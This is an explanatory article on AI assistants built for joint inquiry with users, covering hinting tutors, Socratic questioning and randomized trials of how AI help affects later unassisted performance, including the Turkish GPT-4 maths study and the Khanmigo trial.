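# AI assistants designed to investigate questions with the user

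## What joint inquiry with an AI assistant means

In joint inquiry, an AI assistant and its user both contribute questions, evidence and checks, and the user forms the conclusion. An AI assistant is a program that people question in ordinary language, and it normally gives a direct answer, such as a solution, verdict or recommendation. Some assistants are designed for joint inquiry instead. For example, a maths tutor of this kind asks the pupil for the next step rather than finishing the sum, and a decision aid lays out the evidence without recommending a choice.

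"Inquiry" has a stricter sense in the theory of argument. *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* (Aberdein, 2020) describes how the philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe sorted conversations by their starting situation and goal. An inquiry starts from an open problem on which neither side has a prior commitment. An information-seeking dialogue starts because one party knows something the other doesn't, and ends once that party has shared it. Many questions to a chatbot are of the second kind, such as asking for the capital of Uruguay. In the strict sense, a maths tutor that already has the solution is teaching rather than inquiring. Its work with the pupil still counts as joint inquiry in the wider sense, because the pupil has to reach the conclusion, but its designers can check the result against a known answer, which the designers of other assistants can't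 do.

*Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil, 2024) uses "joint inquiry" for people and language models reasoning together, with the restriction that the assistant explores the reasons with the user and never tries to persuade. The user and the assistant can build one argument together, and either may attack an argument it put forward itself, whereas in a debate each side builds and defends its own case.

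### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, the owner of an online shop put up a new checkout page two weeks ago. Orders have since dropped from about 600 a week to about 510, and the owner asks an assistant whether the new page caused the drop.

A direct answer might be: "Yes, very probably. The drop began when the new page went live, and a clumsy checkout is a common reason for abandoned baskets. Go back to the old page." This answer is quick and may well be right, but it relies only on the timing.

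In a joint inquiry, the assistant might reply: "The timing fits the new page, but it also fits anything else that changed that week. Did an advert stop, or did prices go up? If some customers still saw the old page, we could compare the share who bought on each page over the same two weeks. If that share fell only on the new page, that points to the page. If it fell on both, we could look for a cause that affected everyone. If it fell on neither, fewer people are reaching the checkout, and the problem lies earlier. You may also know of something these figures leave out."

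An example shows why the check is worth making. Suppose 1,000 people a week used to reach the checkout, 60% of them bought, and one customer in five still sees the old page. Three quite different explanations would then each result in 510 orders.

| What happened | People reaching the checkout | Orders on the old page | Orders on the new page | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new page puts buyers off | 1,000 | 59% of 200 = 118 | 49% of 800 = 392 | 510 |
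| Something put all buyers off | 1,000 | 51% of 200 = 102 | 51% of 800 = 408 | 510 |
| Fewer people arrive | 850 | 60% of 170 = 102 | 60% of 680 = 408 | 510 |

A good assistant would mention the limits of this check. With these numbers of customers, chance could produce a gap of up to about five percentage points over two weeks, but it is very unlikely to produce a gap of ten. The groups may also differ for some other reason. If the old page remains only in an outdated version of the shop's app, the people using it may be loyal customers who always bought more, so the owner should compare how often the two groups bought before the change.

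If the first row is true, the direct answer was right and the owner has spent an afternoon confirming it. If either of the other two is true, an owner who followed the direct answer would have scrapped a good page, and sales would have stayed down. Even in the first case, the owner may have changed the page because the old one let fraudulent payments through. The owner would then have to judge whether less fraud is worth losing about 80 orders a week, which comparing the pages can't settle.

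### The moves a designer can choose from

Few assistants do everything in that reply. Most designs lean on one of five moves, which researchers can test separately.

Hinting means giving part of a solution and leaving the rest to the user, for example "look at the share of people who buy, rather than the number of orders". It fails when the assistant gives away the solution it was meant to withhold, which is called answer leakage. An assistant can also present the evidence for and against the page being at fault, without giving a verdict. It can ask a probing question to make users examine their own reasoning or a claim, such as "what would the figures look like if the page were harmless?" It can ask a clarifying question to learn the user's situation or preferences before it answers, such as "did every customer get the new page on the same day?" Or it can contribute to a shared investigation,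 for example by fetching the sales records and running the comparison while the owner rings a few customers. Sharing the investigation helps with sensemaking, which means organising scattered information into an account that can guide a judgment or an action.

Probing and clarifying questions look alike on the screen, and people easily confuse them. *Pocket Guide to Probing Questions*, which Thompson-Grove, Frazer and Dunne wrote for groups of teachers who discuss each other's problems, separates them by whom they serve. A clarifying question is for the person asking. It has a short factual answer and gives the other person nothing new to think about. A probing question is for the person who has the problem, and the test is whether that person has to think before replying. The guide also warns against recommendations phrased as questions. Assistants can make this mistake as easily as teachers,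 for example by asking "have you thought of going back to the old page?" when they mean that the user should go back to it.

The distinction matters because clarifying questions often lead straight to a direct answer. In *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking* (2025), a language model receives a problem with a key fact missing, asks for the fact, and then produces the solution itself. A second language model plays the user. The questions improve the answer but don't engage the user's reasoning. The same question can either inform the assistant or prompt the user to reason, as Bezou-Vrakatseli and her co-authors show with two sample dialogues in which the assistant asks "Why?". In one, a user who prefers Miami to Dubai for a holiday answers that they object to labour practices in Dubai, and the assistant, now better informed about the user, plans a trip to Miami. In the other, a user who wants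 to outlaw abortion answers that it ends a life early. When the assistant asks "So?", the user states the underlying premise that all humans have a right to life. The assistant could then ask about the death penalty, and a user who supports it would have to resolve the contradiction themselves.

### From Socrates to the "provocateur"

Long before language models, people tried to write software that used the method associated with Socrates, exposing contradictions through patient questioning. The first classroom tutoring programs, in the 1960s, took pupils through fixed screens and showed a remedial screen for each wrong choice. According to Fletcher and Kulik's *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, developers had to foresee every state a learner might be in, which proved impossible even for second-grade subtraction.

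SCHOLAR, a program from 1970, worked from a stored network of facts about geography. Collins, Warnock and colleagues (1975), in *Reasoning from Incomplete Knowledge*, wanted to make it Socratic, so Collins tutored students himself and studied the transcripts to find out how. He asked where something was the case, why it was so there, and why it wasn't so elsewhere. His best device was the "near miss". When a student said that rice grows in Louisiana because water is plentiful, the tutor brought up Oregon and Washington, which have the water but grow no rice, so the student had to look for what else rice needs. Collins and his colleagues thought a program could do this while only partly understanding what students typed, since it only had to check which relevant factors they had named. A later program, SOPHIE, trained electronics technicians on a simulated power supply with a hidden fault.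 When a student told it to replace a transistor, it first asked how the part had failed.

These programs could do little except tutor. A language model can attempt an answer to almost anything, so its designers need a reason to make it hold back. *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024), by the Microsoft researcher Advait Sarkar, gives the best-known argument for doing so. It starts from a real exchange in which a history professor asked the Bing chatbot how to evaluate Thomas Jefferson's legacy. The chatbot reported a "general consensus" that Jefferson was complex and contradictory. Sarkar argues that "correct" and "incorrect" are the wrong tests for such a judgment, and that a historian would ask who constructed the account, from which sources, and what rival accounts exist. An assistant could put those questions to the reader, or draw a map of the arguments on each side. Sarkar calls an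 AI in this role a provocateur, which criticises the user's report instead of writing it.

Sarkar's article is an opinion piece and reports no experiment. He concedes that constant criticism would frustrate people, and he leaves open what kind of provocation to show, how much, and when. The Jefferson case also favours his argument because it has no factual answer. The case for holding back needs other support when a question does have one, as the shop owner's does. A related proposal, Herrmann's *AI as a Sparring Partner* (2025), describes an AI that mixes cooperation with competition and adjusts to a level that neither overwhelms nor bores the user. Joint inquiry is broader, since an assistant can share the work without opposing anyone.

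### The case for and against, as claims to test

Three claims support the design. People who do part of the thinking keep or build the skill, whereas cognitive offloading (handing a mental task to a tool) lets it fade. People who have looked at the evidence are more likely to notice when the AI is wrong. And when a decision depends on values, as in the shop owner's tradeoff between fraud and lost orders, the person who lives with the outcome should weigh those values. Experiments can test the first two claims directly. The third is partly a moral claim, but a trial can still show whether people's decisions match what they say they care about.

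One objection to joint inquiry is that it takes time. The owner could spare an afternoon, but a nurse in the middle of a shift may not be able to. Another is that the model may be more accurate than the user, in which case leaving the conclusion to the user makes it worse. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) offers some evidence that people already give AI advice too little weight. Teams answering questions with AI advice missed 3.9% of their chances to gain from it, while the advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. The comparison is rough because the two rates have different bases, and the second rose above 10% when two AI systems agreed on a wrong answer.

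Many users also just want the answer, and withholding it can look paternalistic. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (2026) cites a case in which half of 885 students turned off a tutor's guardrails when given the option. The underlying problem is that too little help leaves students stuck, while too much replaces the thinking they needed to do. Education researchers have called this the assistance dilemma since 2007, and *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) credits it to Koedinger and Aleven.

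### What the trials measure

Assisted performance is how well people do while the AI is available, and unassisted performance is how well they do later without it. One can improve while the other gets worse. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an AI assistant for a series of fraction problems, then removed it for the last three. These participants did better than the control group while they had the AI, but solved 57% of the last three problems without it, compared with the control group's 74%.

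Researchers compare such gaps across tests by dividing them by the standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of scores around the average. Here the SD was about 38 percentage points, so a 17-point gap is roughly 0.45 SD. In a second experiment, with a fairer rule for excluding participants, the loss was 0.20 SD. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) reports a median gain of 0.66 SD across 50 evaluations of tutoring software that predates language models, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 75th. The US Department of Education treats 0.25 SD as the smallest effect that deserves attention.

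An effect size in standard deviations (SD) means little without knowing the test and the comparison group. Kulik and Fletcher found that results depended heavily on whether the evaluators wrote their own test or used a standardised one. They also cite a review of college courses in which students using tutoring software scored 0.86 SD higher than students who had no teaching, 0.37 SD higher than those who had ordinary teaching, and 0.25 SD lower than those who had human tutors. The famous claim that human tutoring raises scores by 2 SD rests on two student dissertations that combined tutoring with a special course method. Across five reviews of human tutoring, the median effect was 0.40 SD.

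Studies of AI advice usually measure over-reliance (accepting AI output when it is wrong) and under-reliance (rejecting or ignoring it when it is right). Participants commonly give a first answer, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes two rates to calculate from these answers, how often people keep a right answer when the AI is wrong and how often they switch from a wrong answer when the AI is right. Ideally, both rates are 1. They leave out people who start with one wrong answer and accept another, whom the broader definition in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) would include, so rates from different trials may not be comparable. The procedure also doesn't work for assistants that offer only evidence or questions, because they give no advice to accept or reject. For these assistants, the fairer measure is whether the user's final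 decision was right.

Many trials also ask people whether they liked the assistant or found it helpful. Their answers matter for whether people will keep using it, but are poor evidence about learning or accuracy. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), students learned more, but their end-of-term ratings of the course or instructor did not detectably change (estimated at −0.11 SD, 95% interval −0.31 to 0.10). The shop owner might reasonably give the quick verdict five stars in all three rows of the table, because the owner cannot yet tell which row is true when rating it.

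## Hints instead of answers: experiments on what people can do afterwards

If the case for joint inquiry is right, people who practise with hints should later do better on their own than people who practise with direct answers. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey and reported the results in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025, and later researchers regularly compare their results with it.

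### A maths class with three kinds of practice

The students, in grades 9 to 11, had four 90-minute sessions that together covered about 15% of a semester's maths. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already studied. The students then worked through practice problems and took a closed-book exam without laptops. Each exam problem used the same idea as one of the practice problems. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

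The classes differed only in what students could use during practice. Some had only their notes and textbook. Others also had a chatbot that ran on GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, and behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT. The remaining classes had the same chat window, but with a tutor instructed to give hints. The school places students in classrooms at random, except for honours classes, which the researchers left out of the main analysis. The researchers then assigned whole classrooms to one of the three arms, so students in each arm should have started out about equally good at maths.

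The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* includes both sets of instructions for an exercise in which students find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The unrestricted chatbot received the problem and instructions to tutor the student and do what the student asked. It usually gave an answer when a student typed "What is the answer?"

The hinting tutor had the correct answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and the steps to it: find the slope of the given line (2/3), recall that parallel lines have the same slope, write the equation through the point, and simplify. It also had teachers' notes on likely mistakes, such as giving the slope as 2 by reading it off before rearranging the equation. The tutor had to ask for the student's work before helping and start with as little information as possible, and it could never give the full solution.

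| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Unrestricted chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Hinting tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

These scores are out of 100, and each AI row shows the average for students without AI plus that arm's estimated effect. The unrestricted chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, or about 0.19 SD. The hinting tutor raised practice scores by 127% and avoided the drop in exam scores, but it did not raise them above those of students without AI. The 95% interval for its effect on exam scores runs from a loss of about three points to a gain of about two, and a two-point gain would be less than 0.1 SD.

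AI tutors have done well in some other comparisons. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, found that pupils who had help from LearnLM, a Google model for tutoring, probably coped better with new problems than pupils who had human tutors alone. *StudentBench* (2026) found equal gains from AI and human tutors on questions from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study. But neither result shows whether students would have learned as much by practising the same problems with a textbook.

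Practice scores were a very poor measure of what the Turkish students had learned. On those scores alone, the hinting tutor looked far better than the textbook. The students also misjudged their own learning. Those with the unrestricted chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the hinting tutor believed they had done significantly better in the exam. One plausible reason practice scores overstated learning is that the tutor could give the next step as a hint and would confirm a correct answer, so a student could get through a four-step problem while working out little of it themselves.

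### Wrong answers or copied answers?

The two AI arms differed in more than hinting, because the tutor also had the correct solutions and the unrestricted chatbot didn't. Bastani and colleagues asked the chatbot "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it was right only 51% of the time. The students who used it may have done badly in the exam because they had learned wrong methods.

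The researchers found few signs of this. Where the chatbot tended to reason wrongly, the practice scores of students using it fell, but there was no clear further drop on the matching exam problems. Arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as reasoning errors did, although high-school students know arithmetic fairly well and should have caught more of these errors if they were reading the working. In the chat logs, students most often just asked for the answer. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were copying, and mention anecdotal reports of similar problems with Khanmigo, another tutor built on GPT-4.

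I find no reason to doubt that copying caused most of the harm, but we can't tell from the experiment how much of the tutor's success came from the hints.

 No class had a chatbot that gave correct answers freely, and none had a hinting tutor without the teachers' solutions.

### After the assistant disappears

Liu and colleagues ruled out wrong answers as a cause. Their assistant, which ran on GPT-5, already had the solution to each fraction problem, so anyone who typed "answer?" immediately got a correct reply. They recruited 1,222 American adults online for three experiments of about 15 minutes each, and removed the assistant before the final test. Participants could skip any problem, and since their pay didn't depend on correct answers, the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

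| Experiment | People recruited | Solved alone: AI group / control group | Skipped: AI group / control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 354 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 667 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 201 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the loss, because it excluded more of the weaker solvers from the control group than from the AI group. Liu and colleagues dropped people who had solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, and hardly anyone solves that few when an assistant supplies the answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group.

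In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a short pretest before anyone had AI. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples and removed it when the AI group lost the AI, so that both groups lost something. The gap in solving shrank to six percentage points, and the gap in skipping could have been due to chance. The third experiment used pairs of short texts from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test. The AI group solved fewer problems, by 0.42 standard deviations, and skipped more.

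The second experiment is the most useful comparison for the Turkish trial. It found a loss of almost the same size (0.20 SD), although its participants were adults, the practice was short and the answers were correct. This makes it less likely that the chatbot's errors caused the harm in Turkey.

A skipped problem counted as unsolved, so giving up could account for up to about half of the gap in each experiment, and the rest would come from people who tried and failed. The fractions test was also narrow, because one of its three problems was an exact repeat from the practice round. People in the control group had already worked through that problem themselves, while many in the AI group had only seen the answer. Everyone took the test right after practice, so the experiments don't show whether the loss would have lasted until the next day.

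At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. The 61% who had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. Those who asked for answers also skipped more problems (13%, against 5% for those who asked for hints). It looks as if direct answers, but not hints, hurt people's later performance.

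### Thinking aloud to a coach

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in what people typed. Adults played the last moves of a board game with an AI coach, then played similar positions alone. The coach had the best next move for every position and would name it on request, so the quality of its advice hardly varied, but the conversations varied a great deal. In the first study, 139 people played Connect Four. In the second, 111 people played Othello. Players in Othello trap and flip each other's discs, and whoever holds more of the 64 discs at the end wins. Another 100 people played Othello with no coach.

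A panel of language models labelled every message, marking some as requests for a solution, such as "What should I do now?", and others as thinking aloud, such as working out that a move would let the opponent block a diagonal. Othello players who thought aloud in a larger share of their messages tended to hold more discs when they later played alone (a correlation of +0.36). Those who asked for solutions in a larger share of their messages tended to hold fewer (−0.22). Both correlations are modest, since 0 means no relation and 1 means that the two measures rank people identically.

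With the coach present, by contrast, players who asked for solutions did better (+0.38), and thinking aloud made no detectable difference (−0.05). The people who did best with the coach tended to do worse without it (−0.31).

Two players show how this can happen. One began with "Where?!" and typed "now?" four times. This player finished in 68 seconds with a narrow win of 33 discs, then averaged 24 discs alone. Another told the coach that they wanted square g2 because it would gain the most pieces, and that White couldn't take the corner afterwards. The coach went through the line and showed that White could. The player hadn't realised that diagonals counted. This player won with 41 discs and then averaged 36 alone, which tied for the best unassisted score in the study. If the player had only asked where to go, the coach couldn't have spotted the mistake.

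Some messages contain reasoning but still leave work to the assistant. "I'm thinking c8, is that any good?" counts as thinking aloud, but messages like it were much more likely to get a direct answer than other thinking aloud.

Players who had used the coach did no worse on average in unassisted games than those who never had it. They held 0.25 more discs per game, a difference well within chance. This is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' results, since the coach also gave answers on request. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues' players were more engaged than most, since the study admitted only people who could write a good prompt and required at least five messages in the Othello game.

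### Who asks for the answer?

In both studies, people chose how to use the AI. Someone who enjoys fractions may ask for a hint and also do well later, even if the hint didn't help.

Liu and colleagues' own data show how large this effect can be. Of the people offered the assistant, 12% said they hadn't used it, and the logs are mostly consistent with this. They had practised in much the same way as the control group, yet they solved 89% of the test problems, compared with the control group's 77%. The AI can hardly have caused that difference, which comes from who these people were. At 12 points, it is as large as the gap between the control group and the people who took answers.

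All these groups did about equally well on the pretest, which suggests they started with similar skill. But this isn't conclusive, because the pretest had only three easy problems and didn't distinguish the non-users, who later did much better than everyone else.

The random assignment does establish an average loss of six points across everyone offered the assistant. If only those who took answers lost anything, they would have lost about ten points each on average, since they make up 61% of the group. That is close to the observed 12, so the numbers are at least consistent with answers causing the loss. But this calculation assumes that hints were harmless, which is still in question. If people who asked for hints also lost something, those who took answers lost less than ten points on average.

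In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 British adults practise fractions, most of them with an assistant. People who often asked for complete answers scored lower on the later test. Confidence is one trait that could account for this link, since those who felt more able to do the task without AI asked for far fewer complete answers and also scored higher. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for confidence, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured.

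Li and colleagues had the same difficulty. They checked whether the link between thinking aloud and later scores could be explained by each player's first move, made before the coach was available, the player's confidence in that move, or self-rated skill. None of these did, but they barely predicted scores even among people who never had a coach, so the check rules out little. The researchers say that thinking aloud may simply be a symptom of paying attention to the board.

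*LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026), a study of students' conversations with a general-purpose assistant, gives another reason for caution. Students' prior achievement and the way they conversed explained roughly 12–30% of the variation in their exam scores. How far the assistant guided them rather than solving things for them explained only one or two percentage points more, which could be chance. However, the assistant nearly always gave substantial help, so there was little guidance to compare.

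### What random assignment adds

Randomly assigning people to get hints or answers spreads keen and confident people about equally across both groups, so a later difference in scores can be attributed to the help they received. The Turkish trial has this advantage, although its tutor also had the teachers' solutions. The cleanest test with adults would give two groups the same model with the same correct solutions, let it answer freely in one group and only hint in the other, and compare both with a third group that practised alone.

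The 2026 experiments with adults come close to this. Maier and colleagues built an assistant that offered guidance by default and gave a complete answer only if someone explicitly asked. People who practised with it solved 62% of a later test on their own, compared with 65% for people who had practised without AI. The difference was not statistically significant, but with about 140 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a loss of six percentage points.

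Some randomly chosen participants also got a short note after each practice problem. It described how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice, without telling them how much help to ask for. With the notes, people asked for complete answers on about one problem in nine instead of one in six. Their later scores rose by five or six points, to roughly the level of the group without AI. Because the notes were assigned at random, differences in motivation can't explain this. But the notes may have helped in other ways, such as by making people think harder about fractions. The evidence is also weak, because the researchers used a one-sided test and the usual 95% interval just includes zero.

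The same experiment also tested rewarding people for doing the work themselves. A correct answer earned ten points if they had used no AI or asked it only for guidance, and one point if they had asked for the complete answer. They used the assistant less, but did no better on the test.

People may keep a new habit after the prompts that encouraged it are gone. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), people who had worked with prompts to reflect on their use of AI wrote clearer and better organised requests once the prompts were removed, scoring 14.4 against 11.1 out of 39. However, they still had the AI, so the result doesn't show what they could do alone. More than a third of them also just pasted in the wording of the task.

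Explaining before getting help is closer to what Li and colleagues' successful players did. *Knowledge Markers* (2026) describes an experiment by Sankaranarayanan in which novice programmers had to find and fix a fault after their AI support was switched off. Eighteen of the 26 who had worked without AI succeeded, compared with 16 of the 26 whose AI had worked only once they could explain what they intended. A difference of two people could easily be chance, and groups this small can't show that having to explain protected anyone's skill.

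Unrestricted access to a chatbot doesn't always harm learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which randomly chosen students could use ChatGPT while they studied a topic. They scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the other students on a test taken immediately afterwards without it. They had mostly asked ChatGPT to explain concepts. The test covered facts and ideas, which students can learn from a good explanation, whereas fractions and equations take practice.

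In *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 132 students on an introductory programming course to an assistant that either asked only questions or gave brief, direct explanations. Neither style gave full solutions, and only some versions of the assistant had access to the problem and the student's code. Afterwards the students had to explain a bug they had fixed, and the groups showed no significant difference in understanding.

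The questions also had drawbacks. Students whose question-only assistant couldn't see their code sent about 11 messages per problem, against four or five in the other groups. Students whose question-only assistant could see their code rated its help with finishing the tasks at 3.5 out of 5, compared with 4.1 to 4.3 for the other three versions. Seven of these 30 students also turned to another chatbot, a higher share than in the other groups, though the difference could be chance. Students who went elsewhere mostly said the assistant hadn't given them enough guidance, and a few said it had led them in circles.

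## Tutors that withhold answers in schools and universities

People in the experiments described so far had little reason to ignore the assistant. They had it for only a few minutes or a few lessons, and Li and colleagues required a minimum number of messages. A school may offer the same kind of tutor every day for a year, and pupils can choose not to use it.

Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, report a two-year trial of an AI tutor called Khanmigo. They believe the trial is the longest experiment on AI tutoring in public schools. Khan Academy, a non-profit that publishes maths videos and exercises online, launched Khanmigo in 2023 after getting early access to GPT-4. An unrestricted chatbot might have done pupils' work for them, so the developers made Khanmigo withhold answers and ask guiding questions.

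### Khanmigo in remedial maths lessons

Hamilton County, Tennessee, holds daily remedial maths sessions for pupils in grades 6 to 8. A teacher or specialist takes four to eight pupils for 25 to 40 minutes. In the trial, some grades spent these sessions on Khan Academy, which chose exercises for each pupil based on their latest result on the district's maths test.

For most of the trial, pupils opened Khanmigo by clicking a chat icon next to each exercise. They could type their own message or click a ready-made one, such as "Help me check my answer", and Khanmigo replied with a hint, a question or a step to try. Oreopoulos and Low paraphrase an exchange with a pupil who had entered 48 as the area of a triangle. Khanmigo asked how the pupil got 48, and the pupil typed "6 x 8". Khanmigo replied that this was the area of a rectangle and asked what to do next for a triangle.

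In each of 18 schools, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy. In total, 28 grades used it and 25 kept their usual remedial lessons. Every school had grades in both groups, so a better head teacher or a richer neighbourhood can't explain the results.

The usual lessons mixed small-group teaching, worksheets and maths software that had no chatbot. Fourteen of the 18 schools used such software at least some of the time. The trial compares the combination of Khan Academy and Khanmigo with these lessons. No group had Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the trial can't directly measure what Khanmigo added.

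### Gains the size of ordinary practice

Pupils in the grades that used Khan Academy practised on the site for about 30 minutes a week, in sessions that would have taken place anyway. On the district's test, they gained 1.3 national percentile ranks a term more than pupils in the other grades. The gain per school year was about 0.06 SD with both years combined, but it was close to zero (0.02 SD) in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second, when pupils practised more. The 95% interval for the second year runs from roughly zero to 0.16 SD, so there was probably a gain that year, but it could be half or twice the estimate.

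Khan Academy used this test to choose the exercises, so the practice may have suited the test unusually well. Tennessee's annual state test doesn't have that problem. Oreopoulos and Low registered it as a main outcome too, but their August 2026 paper doesn't include those results yet.

The paper also gives a larger figure, 0.14 SD, for a full year of participation. Pupils left the remedial sessions once their scores were high enough, and by the second spring about two in five of those assigned to Khan Academy had left, though they still counted in the average. Over the second year, pupils spent about 60% of their terms in the sessions, so the researchers divided 0.084 by roughly 0.6. This assumes that pupils who had left got no lasting benefit from the sessions. If they kept some benefit, 0.14 is too high.

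Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, prefers this figure. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he says the researchers got it by looking only at the pupils who stayed in the sessions for the whole second year. They didn't, and they explain why doing so would be misleading. The pupils who improve most leave first, so counting only those who stay would leave out an effective programme's best results. Among pupils still in the sessions, those in the Khan Academy grades did start each term with lower scores than the others, although the full groups had started out about equal. Khan correctly points out that most of the comparison schools also used software. The trial shows how much better Khan Academy did than those products, and its advantage over no software at all may have been larger.

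It is unclear how much of the gain came from the tutor. Oreopoulos and Low compare it with results from an earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo. In that study, each hour of practice per year was associated with a gain of 0.0047 SD in the average classroom and 0.0086 SD in classrooms where pupils mastered skills most quickly through practice. Pupils in the Tennessee trial averaged 10.8 hours in the second year. At those rates, practice alone would account for a gain of between 0.05 and 0.09 SD, compared with the 0.084 SD found in the trial.

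The tutor may still have contributed something. In the earlier study, weaker pupils gained less per hour than others, so a group of struggling pupils near the top of the range did better than expected. Supervision during the sessions, Khanmigo, or chance could explain that.

The researchers also looked at which pupils in the Khan Academy grades improved most. Each extra skill a pupil mastered per week was associated with end-of-term scores 0.015 SD higher. Each extra weekly chat with Khanmigo was associated with scores 0.006 SD higher, but this association vanished when they compared pupils who had mastered the same number of skills. That comparison could understate Khanmigo's benefit, because if a chat helps a pupil master a skill, holding mastered skills constant removes that benefit from the estimate. Pupils also chose how much to chat, and the keen ones may have improved for other reasons.

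Even if Khanmigo added nothing, the whole programme is cheap. It cost the district about $15 per pupil a year because the staff were already running the sessions. Intensive human tutoring raises scores by 0.2 to 0.4 SD a year but costs several thousand dollars per pupil.

### What pupils typed

Pupils rarely talked to Khanmigo, which is the simplest reason to doubt that it had much effect. For the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched the messages of 563 pupils to records of the exercises they were doing. Although 96% of the pupils messaged Khanmigo at least once, the median pupil did so on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

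| Kind of message | Share of messages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A number or short phrase in reply to Khanmigo's question | 39.4% | "6 x 8" |
| A click on a ready-made request | 24.2% | "Help me check my answer" |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% | "what is perpendicular?" |
| Minimal replies and requests for the answer | 12.6% | "idk" |
| Unrelated to the exercise | 9.3% | "say a joke" |

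These pupils sent about 94,500 messages during exercises over the school year. Of these, 14.5% contained a question or a step of reasoning, an average of about 24 per pupil, or roughly one for every two days of practice. A few heavy users raise this average.

The largest group of messages, those containing only a number or a short phrase, is hard to interpret. A pupil who types "6 x 8" in reply to Khanmigo's question about where 48 came from has answered properly, and the records of a good Socratic lesson might consist mostly of such replies. But a pupil who is guessing would type much the same thing. If all these replies came from pupils who were thinking, more than half of all the messages would reflect mathematical work.

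A pupil's silence after a mistake is also ambiguous. Oreopoulos and Low attribute it mainly to motivation, because asking for help takes effort now, the benefit comes later, and struggling pupils are the least likely to ask. That may well be right, but some pupils will have spotted their own mistake, and others could ask a teacher who had only a few pupils to look after. The message records don't distinguish these cases. Pupils who did start a conversation after a mistake usually continued it, with a median of three messages and an average of six and a half.

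When Khanmigo asked a pupil about the rows and columns of a rectangle, the pupil demanded the answer, saying that the exercise was already marked wrong and there was no point in doing it again. A better hint would hardly have helped, because the pupil needed a reason to care about the next attempt.

### When the tutor starts the conversation

On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo so that its window opened shortly after an exercise loaded, without pupils having to click. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils sent a message, either overall or after mistakes, or in how many messages they sent once they had started. This is only a before-and-after comparison, and a new term was starting at about the same time. Still, if the click had been the main obstacle, more pupils should have started chatting.

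Khan had already told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that the tutor was a "non-event" for most students. In *Khanmigo's First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, he describes a later redesign in which Khanmigo is part of the exercise and prompts pupils to explain how they reached an answer. Pupils no longer need to realise that they are stuck or work out what to ask, but they can still decline to reply.

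Khan rejects the view that AI tutoring has failed. He says the first version probed the reasoning of pupils who engaged with it, much as a human tutor would, and that the mistake was placing it beside the exercises. The message records are consistent with his account but don't establish it, because there is hardly any evidence of what pupils learned from the conversations they did have. Khan also mentions rising maths scores in Newark, New Jersey, but those concern Khan Academy as a whole, not the tutor alone.

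The best evidence on a tutor that starts the conversation comes from a shorter experiment in the same district. For *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) built a maths practice site, NUMI, which more than 6,000 middle-school pupils used for one class period. About half, chosen at random, had an AI tutor that appeared after a mistake, took them through smaller steps and avoided giving the answer. The rest used the site without the tutor, a comparison that the Khanmigo trial lacked.

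The researchers also randomized whether pupils had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. Without this rule, a pupil who makes a mistake can look at the solution and skip ahead. The rule makes copying useless because the pupil has to solve the next question too. The researchers expected this to give pupils a reason to listen to the tutor.

With the rule alone, pupils attempted between four and five more questions in the first exercise and were 29 percentage points more likely to reach three right answers in a row, but they showed no clear gain on a test a week later. Pupils who had the tutor completed about one question fewer and spent around 1.6 minutes longer on a question, but they were more often right, especially on the attempt straight after a mistake.

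A week later, among pupils who had practised under the rule, those with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher on the question that matched the first exercise. They did no better on the matching question from a topic they hadn't practised, which suggests that the gain came from the practice and not from abler pupils in the tutor group. Practising the topic at all raised scores by about the same amount.

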